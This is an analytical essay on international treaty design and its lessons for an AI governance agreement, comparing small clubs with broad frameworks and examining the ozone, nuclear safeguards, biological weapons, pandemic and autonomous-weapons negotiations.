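Many international organisations began with a few members and expanded. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that there can be a strategic reason for this. If a few committed states set a demanding rule and admit others only when they are ready to accept it, the organisation can achieve deeper cooperation than if everyone had taken part from the start. A suitable voting rule prevents the later members from weakening the original demands.

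Take five states whose preferred depths are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 out of 10. Suppose they all sign a framework and then try to deepen it one step at a time by consensus. They stop at 2, because the most reluctant state blocks the next step. (If the others could credibly offer it a single choice between a deeper rule and none, it might accept nearly 4, which is almost as far above its preference as zero is below.)

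Now suppose the states at 6, 8 and 9 start alone and agree on a depth of 6. They then offer membership on the same terms, along with benefits such as shared safety research and access to chips. Say these benefits are worth 3 units to a newcomer, which joins if the gap between the club's depth and its own preference is smaller than that. The state at 4 joins because its gap is 2, while the state at 2 stays out because its gap is 4. Once inside, the state at 4 may want to relax the rule, but under consensus the founders can block that with the same veto that kept the broad framework shallow.

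The new member can also stop the club from going deeper. If the founder at 6 later came to prefer 8, the three founders could have moved to 8 by themselves, but now they need the new member's consent. Founders with a consensus rule should therefore finish deepening the agreement before they admit new members. Majority voting among all five would also produce a depth of 6, since three want at least that much. The states at 2 and 4 might then refuse to join because the others could outvote them.

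So far each state has counted equally. The next comparison weights each state by its share of the world's frontier AI training and counts non-members as zero. In the last column, the state at 2 is the leading AI developer, with 70 percent of the training, and the others have 7.5 percent each.

| Arrangement | Depth for members | Average depth if each state has 20% of training | Average depth if the state at 2 has 70% |
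|---|---|---|---|
| All five, by consensus | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Three founders | 6 | 3.6 | 1.35 |
| Founders and the state at 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| All five on the founders' terms | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The club does much better than the shallow agreement if states have equal shares of training, but worse if a dominant developer stays outside, even after the fourth state joins. The four-member club does better only if the missing state has less than two-thirds of the training. Companies could make the result worse by moving their largest runs to that state. Averages can also make both arrangements look better than they are. If a single dangerous run could cause a catastrophe, a strict rule covering 30 percent of training would leave most of the danger in place, but a depth of 2 for everyone might not prevent the catastrophe either.

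The club's best chance is to bring in the leading developer. In the example, this requires membership benefits worth more than 4 units to that state. A club whose members control essential chipmaking equipment might be able to provide them, but meetings and shared research alone probably would not be enough, because the leading developer would have the least to learn.

A climate model offers some support for starting small and then widening the talks. *A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* (Karatayev and colleagues, 2020) found that regional agreements followed by global ones led to faster mitigation than either kind alone or both at once. The benefit depended on switching at the right moment. For AI, the leading developer's position could change considerably while the club is still recruiting. If its lead grows, the developer will need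 the club's benefits less, and the founders may have to offer it a weaker rule than their original one.

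## How often are the promised protocols adopted, and how deep are they?

Starting with a framework is risky because the promised protocol may come late or never. Most of the famous earlier frameworks did lead to a protocol, though seldom quickly.

| Framework agreement | Adopted | First protocol adopted | Protocol in force | Years to adoption | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
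| Mediterranean pollution | 1976 | 1976 | 1978 | 0 | 2 |
| Long-range air pollution | 1979 | 1984 | 1988 | 5 | 9 |
| Ozone layer | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 | 2 | 4 |
| Climate change | 1992 | 1997 | 2005 | 5 | 13 |
| Biodiversity | 1992 | 2000 | 2003 | 8 | 11 |
| Desertification | 1994 | None by the end of 2024 | – | – | – |
| Tobacco | 2003 | 2012 | 2018 | 9 | 15 |

Among the six frameworks that led to a protocol, the median wait for it to take effect was ten years. That is a long time in AI; at the end of 2016, researchers had not yet published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's leading models. In the earlier example, where a protocol loses half its value every two years, a six-year wait was enough to make the framework the worse choice. Only the ozone and Mediterranean protocols took effect in less than six years.

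Ratification accounts for much of the delay. Negotiators took about five and a half years to get from the climate convention to the Kyoto Protocol, and governments then took more than seven years to bring it into force. Its first emission limits, which covered 2008 to 2012, began 16 years after the convention.

Some of these first protocols also did very little. The 1984 air pollution protocol only shared out the cost of a monitoring network. A 1985 protocol required sulphur cuts of at least 30 percent, and it took effect before the 1984 one. The Mediterranean states were the fastest, adopting a protocol on dumping on the same day as their convention. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom criticised their regime for removing every meaningful restriction on dumping.

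Tobacco had the longest wait for a protocol, but the delay probably did less harm there. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* explains that the tobacco convention already contained the principal duties and that the protocol added rules on illicit trade. Uruguay relied heavily on the convention to defend its cigarette packaging rules against a tobacco company and won in 2016, two years before the protocol took effect. The desertification convention has regional annexes but no protocol, and its members were still disagreeing about a possible one on drought when they met in December 2024.

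### Most environmental treaties never gain a protocol

People remember these frameworks partly because they led to protocols, so they are a poor guide to the average. *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) followed 371 environmental agreements that three or more states concluded between 1945 and 2015. By the end of 2015, 85 of them (23 percent) had gained at least one protocol and 75 (20 percent) had gained at least one amendment to the treaty itself. The other changes were amendments to protocols. The remaining 230 agreements (62 percent) had never formally changed. One is the 1977 convention against hostile environmental modification, although new techniques for modifying the environment have appeared since.

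The share of promised protocols that states adopted could be well above or well below 23 percent. That figure comes from a sample of all sorts of environmental treaties, only 21 percent of which mention additions such as protocols or annexes. Some treaties may have mentioned protocols and never gained one, while others may have gained one that nobody had planned.

The figure happens to match the break-even probability in the earlier comparison of a framework with a complete treaty, but the two are unrelated. That example assumed a valuable protocol, whereas Laurens and colleagues count a funding arrangement the same as a ban on dangerous chemicals.

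They then asked which treaties change faster. Their model estimates how the features of a treaty go together with the chance of a change at any given moment, and it restarts the clock after each change. A ratio of 2 means that a treaty with the feature is twice as likely to change at that moment as an otherwise similar treaty without it. The main results, with protocols and amendments analysed separately, are:

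| Feature of the original treaty | Ratio for protocols | Ratio for amendments |
|---|---|---|
| A regular meeting of member states | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| A procedure for amending or adding to the treaty | No clear effect | 5.2 |
| One point more disagreement among signatories, on a scale based on UN votes | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| One more type of restriction in the text, such as a limit on trade or emissions | No clear effect | No clear effect |
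| Another 10 percent of the signatories have not ratified | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The first row supports the usual advice to create a conference of the parties at the start. However, in the main analysis, which combines protocols and amendments, the effect is statistically significant only when the most frequently changed treaties are excluded. States that intend to keep negotiating are also more likely to set up a conference, so that intention may explain some of the difference.

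Treaties with a procedure for changing them tend to be amended faster, but they don't tend to adopt protocols faster. This is only weak evidence that clauses about future protocols fail to produce them. 70 percent of the treaties have provisions on amendments, so this row mostly measures the effect of those provisions.

The result on restrictions fits less well with the idea that states start shallow and go deeper. If they often did, treaties with few restrictions should gain protocols faster than treaties with many, but they don't. When Laurens and colleagues combined protocols and amendments, treaties with more restrictions changed faster. They suggest that states may monitor serious commitments more carefully and adjust them more often. However, their measure counts eight kinds of restriction in the treaty text, and a treaty can restrict many things without changing states' behavior much.

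Disagreement among the signatories fits the case for frameworks better. Governments that disagree may sign something general and keep bargaining, which would explain why their treaties gain protocols faster. Low ratification may have a similar effect, since a state that signs but doesn't ratify shows the others that its objections are serious. China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it offered developing countries no money or technology. The members created a fund for developing countries in 1990, and China joined the following year. But reluctant signatories might instead delay ratification because they already expect a revision, in which case the delay wouldn't be the cause of the revision.

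New members can also weaken or strengthen a treaty. A small group of mostly whaling states concluded the 1946 whaling convention to keep whale stocks large enough to hunt. By 1982 it had 37 members, many of which wanted to protect whales, and the members set the limit for commercial catches at zero. The founders of an AI club can lose control in the same way. A state that joins an agreement to manage the risks of frontier training might later be outvoted by members that want to stop the training.

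### Do broad and shallow agreements get deeper?

A count of protocols cannot settle whether regimes deepen. George Downs and several colleagues looked at this more directly in the 1990s. They were responding to scholars whom they called transformationalists, who argue that governments come to want more cooperation by taking part in it. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes the design that these scholars recommend:

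- let nearly every state join;
- ask for little at first, with few targets or timetables;
- require near unanimity for decisions;
- deal with violations through negotiation and avoid coercion.

The researchers studied 50 environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Fourteen of these had all four features when states signed them. In another seven, a smaller group had started with much stronger enforcement and admitted other states later. The researchers scored each agreement's depth by comparing what its members were doing at signature with published accounts of what they did afterwards.

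The median agreement that started small was 53 percent deeper than the median broad one, and nearly a third of the broad agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the number of members. Membership of the agreements that started small grew by an average of 308 percent, which would take a group of five to about 20. Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom published the wider critique in 2000 as *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design*.

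This is the closest anyone has come to testing the question, but the test is rough. With only seven agreements in one group, a single fast-growing treaty could account for much of the 308 percent. The depth score also counts every change after signature as an effect of the treaty, including changes that cheaper technology would have caused anyway. And the research dates from 1997, when several important frameworks were young and the states in the climate convention had not yet adopted the Kyoto Protocol.

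The broad agreements also differed from the small ones in several ways, and only the second item on the list, asking for little at first, resembles deferral. The broad agreements might have stayed shallow because of the near-unanimity rule or the lack of enforcement, and a framework with majority voting and a few firm duties might have done much better. The results are therefore stronger evidence against combining all four features than against deferring detail.

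Downs also reports that 35 of the same 50 agreements had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five had provisions too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, a fine or enforcement in domestic courts or agencies. The correlation between depth and the level of enforcement was 0.74, so states evidently attach enforcement to agreements that demand a lot from them. Downs acknowledges that this doesn't prove the enforcement works, because states may be mistaken about what they need. A clean test would compare deep agreements that differ only in enforcement, but few deep agreements lack it.

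Downs recommends starting small only when the first members would gain substantially from their agreement even while others stay out. In security this is often impossible. Downs gives the example of a ban on anti-missile research, which would achieve almost nothing if only developing countries joined.

### Do treaties change what states do?

The largest review of whether treaties achieve their aims is a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, Hoffman writes that the ten-year project searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. The statistical analysis used the 82 of higher quality.

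*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the results for policymakers, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. In those five areas, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference.

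Frameworks typically leave sanctions for later. If Poirier and Hoffman are right, these frameworks postpone the only feature supported by evidence. They conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. This seems too strong because, as they acknowledge, a finding of no measurable effect can mean that a treaty failed or that nobody has studied it well enough.

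The ozone treaties show how an average can mislead. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, every member of the United Nations later ratified it, and the world had phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. Researchers often measure a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members. That comparison is impossible once every country has joined, so the most successful treaties can be among the hardest to evaluate.

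Two other findings bear on frameworks. Treaties had smaller effects when more countries took part in negotiating them, perhaps because negotiators weakened the terms to reach consensus. Poirier and Hoffman call this pattern only suggestive. Studies also found larger effects when they measured at signature rather than at ratification or entry into force. This may favour frameworks, because states can sign them early and begin to change their behaviour at once. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, so the timing doesn't prove that signing caused the change. And if the effect really is strongest at the start, a regime that is supposed to become effective gradually will be harder to rely on.

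Signing can also benefit governments that don't intend to change. The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that breaking them will have few consequences.

### What a count of protocols leaves out

A protocol can enter into force without the states that matter most. The 1985 sulphur protocol did so without Britain, Poland or the United States, all major emitters. The first biodiversity protocol, which regulates trade in living genetically modified organisms, lacks the United States, Argentina and Canada, which are among the largest growers of modified crops. Laurens and colleagues would count both the same way as the Montreal Protocol.

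High compliance is not a much better measure, because a protocol that every member obeys may be very effective or may require almost nothing. Bernauer, in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, sets out the argument that states often comply with weakly enforced agreements because those agreements require so little of them.

Counting formal changes can also make a regime look less active than it is. States have never amended the 1996 convention that protects sea turtles in the Americas, but its conference has adopted many resolutions. Laurens and colleagues could not include such decisions because nobody has collected them on a large scale. An AI agreement whose conference regularly tightened its testing guidelines would look just as inactive in their data.

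The most serious omission is the talks that never produced a treaty. A database of agreements starts at signature, and the attempts that failed before then leave no entry. This matters because the main argument for a framework is that more attempts will succeed. An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the omission can be:

| | Complete treaty | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 10 |
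| Signed | 4 | 9 |
| Deep regime in the end | 3 | 4 |
| Success among signed agreements | 75% | 44% |
| Success among all attempts | 30% | 40% |

A researcher who could see only the signed agreements would recommend complete treaties, although frameworks did better. The same limitation could also lead a researcher to favor frameworks wrongly. Some states sign a framework after giving up on a complete treaty, while others never attempt one because a framework is available. Databases don't record those missed opportunities either.

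Even a full list of attempts would not remove the selection problem already described, because keen and reluctant states may choose different forms of treaty. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, adds that the problem a treaty addresses influences both its design and its results. Relatively few factories made ozone-depleting chemicals, while millions of people could trade illegally in endangered species. The ozone rules were therefore much easier to enforce, and states also wrote different monitoring and enforcement provisions for the two treaties. Attributing the whole difference in results to those provisions would ignore the effect of the small number of factories.

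Statistical controls help only if states facing similar problems sometimes choose different designs, because otherwise there is nothing to compare. Mitchell thinks negotiators have some freedom, and recommends comparing treaties on nearly identical problems, such as the agreements on high-seas tuna fishing. Differences among them are more likely to reflect negotiators' choices. But if all the tuna agreements share a feature, the comparison cannot show what would happen without it. The conclusions also may not apply to other kinds of problems.

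AI has no equivalent set of treaties to compare. The supply of advanced chips is concentrated, as CFC production was, which is encouraging, but a trained model is far easier to copy and smuggle than a chemical plant. Even *Beyond a piecemeal approach* warns that a framework convention on AI could be ineffective "like many framework conventions before it" without the specific early duties the paper recommends.

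## Why did some open-ended treaties grow strong while others stalled?

Averages across hundreds of treaties do little to explain why one second stage succeeds and another fails, so this section follows a few treaties closely. Negotiators left something central open in treaties on the ozone layer, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and pandemics. The results range from a near-total phase-out of CFCs to an agreement that no state can yet sign. The treaties differed in what was left open, who was supposed to settle it, by when, under what voting rule, and what would happen if nobody settled it.

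### Ozone: cuts that applied unless states voted against them

States adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985 after failing to agree on limits for CFCs, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most aerosol uses, as some of them already had at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity that its own factories had not yet reached. Each side was more or less asking the other to adopt its existing policy. The convention therefore requires only "appropriate measures". In a separate resolution, the conference called for talks on a CFC protocol, which states would adopt in 1987 if possible.

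The negotiators would have faced no penalty for missing that date, but they met it anyway, for reasons that had more to do with CFCs than with the convention. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, said in 1986 that it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created the demand. A company that expects to sell the replacement has less reason to fight limits, and may well want them to apply to its foreign competitors too.

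The protocol of September 1987 left much less open. The original text, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), required each party to hold its CFC consumption to the 1986 level from the middle of 1989. The limit then fell to 80 percent of that level in July 1993 and to 50 percent in July 1998. Developing countries that used very few CFCs could delay each step by ten years.

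The cut to 50 percent would take effect by default unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Tightening the limits was easier. If the parties could not reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting could tighten them, provided they represented at least half of total consumption.

A country with 40 percent of the consumption could have saved the 1998 cut by itself, because the others would have had only 60 percent, less than the two-thirds needed to cancel it. But it could not have blocked a stricter limit by itself, because 60 percent was enough to pass one.

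The protocol calls these decisions adjustments. They bind every party, including any that voted against them, and normally take effect without ratification six months after the UN circulates them. The parties adopted the first set, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), in London in June 1990, and it took effect the following March. The next set, adopted in Copenhagen in 1992, also bound every party, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The parties have generally reached consensus on adjustments, although the possibility of losing a vote gives governments a good reason to compromise.

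The limits tightened quickly. The consolidated text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lowers the CFC limit for developed countries to 25 percent of the 1986 level in January 1994 and to zero in January 1996, apart from exemptions such as essential uses. So these countries had to stop using CFCs two and a half years before the original schedule would have required them to halve their use.

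The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with parties. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. From 1993, any CFCs a party exported to those countries counted towards its own limit. The parties could exempt a country that showed it was meeting the same limits, so the restrictions fell mainly on free riders. The trade rules weakened the bargaining position of countries that stayed out, while the scheduled cuts protected those that wanted action.

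An amendment in the records of UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, removed the original requirement that the majority in a vote account for half of consumption. A vote now needs a majority among developing countries and another among the rest. Weighting votes by consumption had favoured the countries that had done most of the damage, and would have been hard to keep while asking China and India to join. An AI agreement that weighted votes by computing capacity could draw the same complaint.

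### Nuclear safeguards: a fast answer that was too narrow

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans all but five of its members from making nuclear weapons. In *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, George Bunn (2006), an American lawyer who helped negotiate the treaty, writes that the biggest issue still unresolved between the US and Soviet negotiators in 1966 was how to verify this ban. He adds that a ban on transferring weapons seemed very difficult to verify, since inspectors could hardly detect one government secretly giving another a bomb design.

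The treaty's Article III requires each non-nuclear member to accept inspections under a separate agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The original members had to begin talks within 180 days of the treaty taking effect in March 1970, and each agreement had to be in force within 18 months of the start of talks, so the final deadline was about March 1972.

The IAEA already had inspectors and a governing board, so nobody had to create an institution first. The board set up a committee in April 1970, and it started work in June. Ungerer, West Germany's representative, said the task was simple on paper, because the committee only had to write guidelines for the agency's head to use in negotiations, but technically rather complicated. By April 1971 the committee had produced a model agreement, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. One part covers legal, financial and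 administrative obligations, and the other covers detailed inspection procedures. According to the IAEA's 1971 account, the committee reached consensus on every difficult point without a vote.

A model safeguards agreement left each state with little to bargain over. Finland's agreement was the first to take effect, in February 1972, just within the deadline. Other states missed it. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 but did not conclude its safeguards agreement until 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). North Korea joined in December 1985 but had no agreement in force until April 1992.

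The treaty set no automatic penalty for states that finished their inspection talks late. But its members may not export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless the material is under safeguards. This gave governments that wanted to buy reactors and fuel a strong reason to accept inspectors. Governments that could build their own reactors had less reason to. The ban on weapons applied even before a state had finished its inspection talks.

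The weakness was that the committee's model agreement relied on states' own declarations. *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2019) explains that a state declares how much nuclear material it has at the start and then reports every change. Inspectors check the material against these reports, much as auditors would. If a state declares 100 kilograms, imports 20 and exports 15, they should find 105. They would still find 105 if the state were secretly enriching other uranium in a building it had never mentioned.

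Doubts about the IAEA's safeguards were public long before anyone fixed them. According to *INFCIRC 153 after 25 years* (1997), after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, people questioned whether the IAEA would have detected military misuse of the reactor in time for anyone to act. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large undeclared weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The model agreement allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency had hardly used them. When it requested one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

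An IAEA committee then negotiated a Model Additional Protocol in 1996 and 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) documents the process at length. States that accept the protocol must declare much more of their nuclear industry and research. They must also admit inspectors to more places at short notice and let them take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. But each state must give its consent again, and there is no deadline for doing so. Iran signed an additional protocol in 2003, a year after the agency began investigating allegations of secret nuclear work there, and stopped applying it in 2006.

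The deadlines therefore produced an inspection system within about two years, which few of the frameworks in the previous section managed. But they could not make the system adequate, and the parties took another 26 years to agree on a remedy for its main blind spot. AI inspectors who could check only the training runs that companies had reported would have the same blind spot.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

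The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It provides for no inspections, and its negotiators did not strictly defer them, because the treaty names no body or date for adding them. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, went on to build an enormous secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

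In 1994, members deferred the detail by setting up a group to negotiate a binding protocol. They later aimed to finish before their review conference at the end of 2001. The group worked by consensus, and if it failed, the convention would continue as before, so a government that disliked inspections would lose nothing if the group missed the deadline.

By the spring of 2001 the group's chair had produced a complete draft, with declarations of relevant facilities, visits, investigations of suspected violations and a new organisation to run them. In July the United States rejected both the draft and the general approach. It argued that the inspections would expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets without catching a determined cheat. In December it proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference was suspended for a year. When it resumed, the members agreed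 only to annual meetings on selected topics.

The consensus rule is only part of the explanation. The other governments could have signed the protocol among themselves but chose not to. Several had their own objections to the draft, and a protocol without the country with the largest biotechnology industry may have seemed hardly worth the expense.

The American objection also had some merit. The equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a small laboratory can destroy its stock before inspectors arrive. Visits would probably have been more useful against a programme as large as the Soviet one, which needed large plants and thousands of staff. It was fair to ask whether that benefit outweighed the risk of false reassurance, but rejecting the draft left members with no routine way to investigate programmes of any size.

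Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention has 189 members in 2026 but still no independent inspection body. In 2022 the members created a working group on strengthening the convention. When the group met in Geneva in December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

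The task has since grown. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures must now also cover risks from AI and threats to agriculture and materiel. A protocol adopted in 2001 would have needed updating too, but its members would have had inspectors and an organisation to build on.

### Pandemics: no annex, no treaty

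WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after about three years of talks, without settling its most contentious part. Governments and companies want fast access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, wherever these appear. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Article 12 establishes a system for this exchange but leaves the system's definitions, contract terms and even its legal nature to an annex (WHO, 2025).

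The article does fix one important detail, the share of production that goes to the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must aim to make 20 percent of its output available to the WHO as it is produced, and must donate at least 10 percent. A company making 100 million doses a month would aim to supply 20 million, at least 10 million of them free.

The dispute over the annex is holding up most of the modalities phase. No state can sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, has adopted the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications. Its other provisions, including those on local production and financing, have to wait too. The working group negotiating the annex must also finish it before preparing the conference's rules of procedure and budget, and a planned supply network.

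This strict condition prevents the problem in the earlier example of chips and inspections, where one state collected its benefit before making its concession. Countries that mainly want quicker warning of outbreaks cannot bring that half of the bargain into force while vaccine sharing remains a promise. Article 12 adds a second safeguard by requiring all parts of the exchange system to start at the same time.

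The working group was supposed to deliver the annex to the Assembly in May 2026. At the start of that month, WHO (2026) announced that the negotiators needed more time. The Assembly gave them until May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026).

The main dispute was over when companies would have to commit themselves. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) blame the missed deadline partly on richer countries' reluctance to accept a binding contract when a user obtains a pathogen or its sequence. Their report, *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries*, was written for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Pakistan accused some states of trying to "hollow out Article 12" through a hybrid system with one open and one controlled route to the data. Developing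 countries had already accepted one deferral and were refusing another, and Namibia insisted that the question of contracts could not go to a later conference of the parties.

Much more basic matters were also unresolved. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September governments were still debating whether the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential should use the word "including" or "comprised of". The choice determines whether the definition is open-ended or closed, and so how much each side is promising. Governments had moved closer to agreement on combining a list of known pathogens with a risk assessment for new ones. But they had not agreed whether sharing a pathogen would be a legal duty, because many countries first wanted to know what they would receive in return.

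The ninth round of talks, in November 2026, brought clear progress on access and benefits but no agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds are due in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that the members have reaffirmed the May 2027 deadline.

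Adopting the annex by majority vote would probably not make it work, because the system depends on vaccine companies signing contracts with the WHO, and outvoting the governments of the countries where they are based would not make them sign. The Assembly can adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, and one of its committees approved the agreement itself in 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The agreement's own voting rules are more flexible, with amendments by a three-quarters majority and technical annexes that bind every party that does not opt out, but these rules cannot be used until the agreement enters into force.

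The signature rule works best if delay hurts both sides about equally, which is doubtful here. When the November talks opened, Pakistan's delegate disputed the view that manufacturers can obtain pathogens as sequence information anyway, replying that having data available somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That is true, but a company with the sequence can start work on a vaccine. If most companies can get what they need without the annex, delay hurts the countries waiting for guaranteed doses, not the companies.

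If a pandemic began now, governments would have only the resolution's request that they follow the agreement voluntarily. Negotiators could have reduced this risk with an interim rule, though they would have had to bargain over that too. They could perhaps have modelled it on the WHO's framework for pandemic influenza, under which companies that receive virus samples promise benefits by contract. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's head, similarly argued for modest ambitions in November, telling delegates, "You do not need to design a perfect system for all time."

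### Did the designs matter, or only the problems?

| | Ozone | Nuclear safeguards | Biological weapons | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left open | Limits on CFCs | How to inspect | Verification, omitted in 1972 | Pathogen access and benefit-sharing |
| Who had to settle it | A later diplomatic conference | The IAEA and each state | A negotiating group, from 1994 | A working group, then the Assembly |
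| Deadline | 1987, if possible | 18 months from the start of talks | The 2001 review conference | May 2026, now May 2027 |
| Voting rule | Since 1987, a qualified majority can tighten limits | Consensus in practice | Consensus | Consensus in practice |
| If talks failed | Before 1987, no limits; afterwards, the scheduled cuts | The weapons ban and export limits still applied | The ban continued without inspections | No state can sign |
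| Result | Protocol in two years; CFC limit at zero in developed countries from 1996 | Model agreement in 1971; main blind spot addressed in 1997 | No protocol by December 2026 | No annex by December 2026 |

A sceptic could attribute the differences in this table to the problems the treaties address rather than to their voting rules or deadlines. CFCs came from a few factories and had substitutes. Inspectors can weigh and measure nuclear material. Biological weapons are harder to inspect for, because germs reproduce and the same equipment serves medicine and war. The pandemic talks are about dividing scarce vaccines between rich and poor countries, which would be hard under any procedure.

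Good evidence supports this view. The 1985 ozone negotiators and the biological weapons negotiators both set a target date with no consequences for missing it, but only the ozone talks succeeded. The 1972 biological weapons treaty also committed its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, with no deadline. Those talks took two decades but produced the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has its own inspectorate. Many of the same governments, with the same rivalries, accepted inspections for chemical weapons but not for biological ones.

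Comparisons within a single treaty give more support to the view that design matters, because the problem stays roughly the same. At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone adopted adjustments for chemicals they already controlled and an amendment that added new chemicals and a fund for developing countries. The adjustments bound every party from March 1991, while the amendment took effect only in August 1992, and only for states that had ratified it. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude the basic safeguards agreement but can decline the Additional Protocol, and some of the states that worry inspectors most have declined it.

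Neither comparison is perfect, because controlling new chemicals and creating a fund were bigger commitments than tightening limits on old chemicals, and the Additional Protocol is more intrusive than the agreement it supplements. Mitchell's point that problems influence designs also applies, since governments might never have let a majority tighten CFC limits if substitutes had looked impossible. But the two procedures directly explain the difference in speed at London, since only the amendment had to wait for ratifications.

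AI has features of both the easy and the hard cases. Computing capacity is concentrated enough for a treaty to apply a default limit to the biggest training runs and let a qualified majority tighten it. But once a model has been copied, no voting rule will bring it back under control, and the same is true of a pathogen's genetic sequence once it has been published.

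## What happened when states tried to add rules on autonomous weapons to an existing framework treaty?

Since 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty, have been discussing autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The treaty, its regular conferences and its procedure for adding protocols were already decades old. In November 2026 most members wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Because any state can block a decision, they settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

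### How the convention adds rules

States adopted the convention in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians and soldiers indiscriminately. Almost all of its rules on particular weapons are in protocols rather than the main text. States adopted the first three protocols, on undetectable fragments, mines and incendiary weapons, with the convention. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can decline the others. The 128 members include the United States, Russia, China and Israel.

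A majority of members can call a conference to consider a new protocol, but agreeing on an agenda and adopting a protocol both require consensus. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), argues that consensus began as an aspiration and gradually became a requirement. A new protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and only for the states that accept it. A government that dislikes a proposed rule can therefore decline the protocol or stop everyone else from adopting it.

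Adding rules to the treaty worked well for blinding lasers. Sweden and the Red Cross had campaigned against them since the 1980s, and in 1995 the First Review Conference adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. Hardly any army had such a weapon, so states banned a new technology before it spread, which is what many people hope to do with AI. But the ban was narrow and required armies to give up little. They kept their laser rangefinders, which can damage eyes by accident. The protocol also has no inspections. The US Defense Department had resisted a ban for years and changed its policy only shortly before the conference.

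The same conference could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, and in 1996 it tightened the rules on them instead. Members added a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003 and have added none since.

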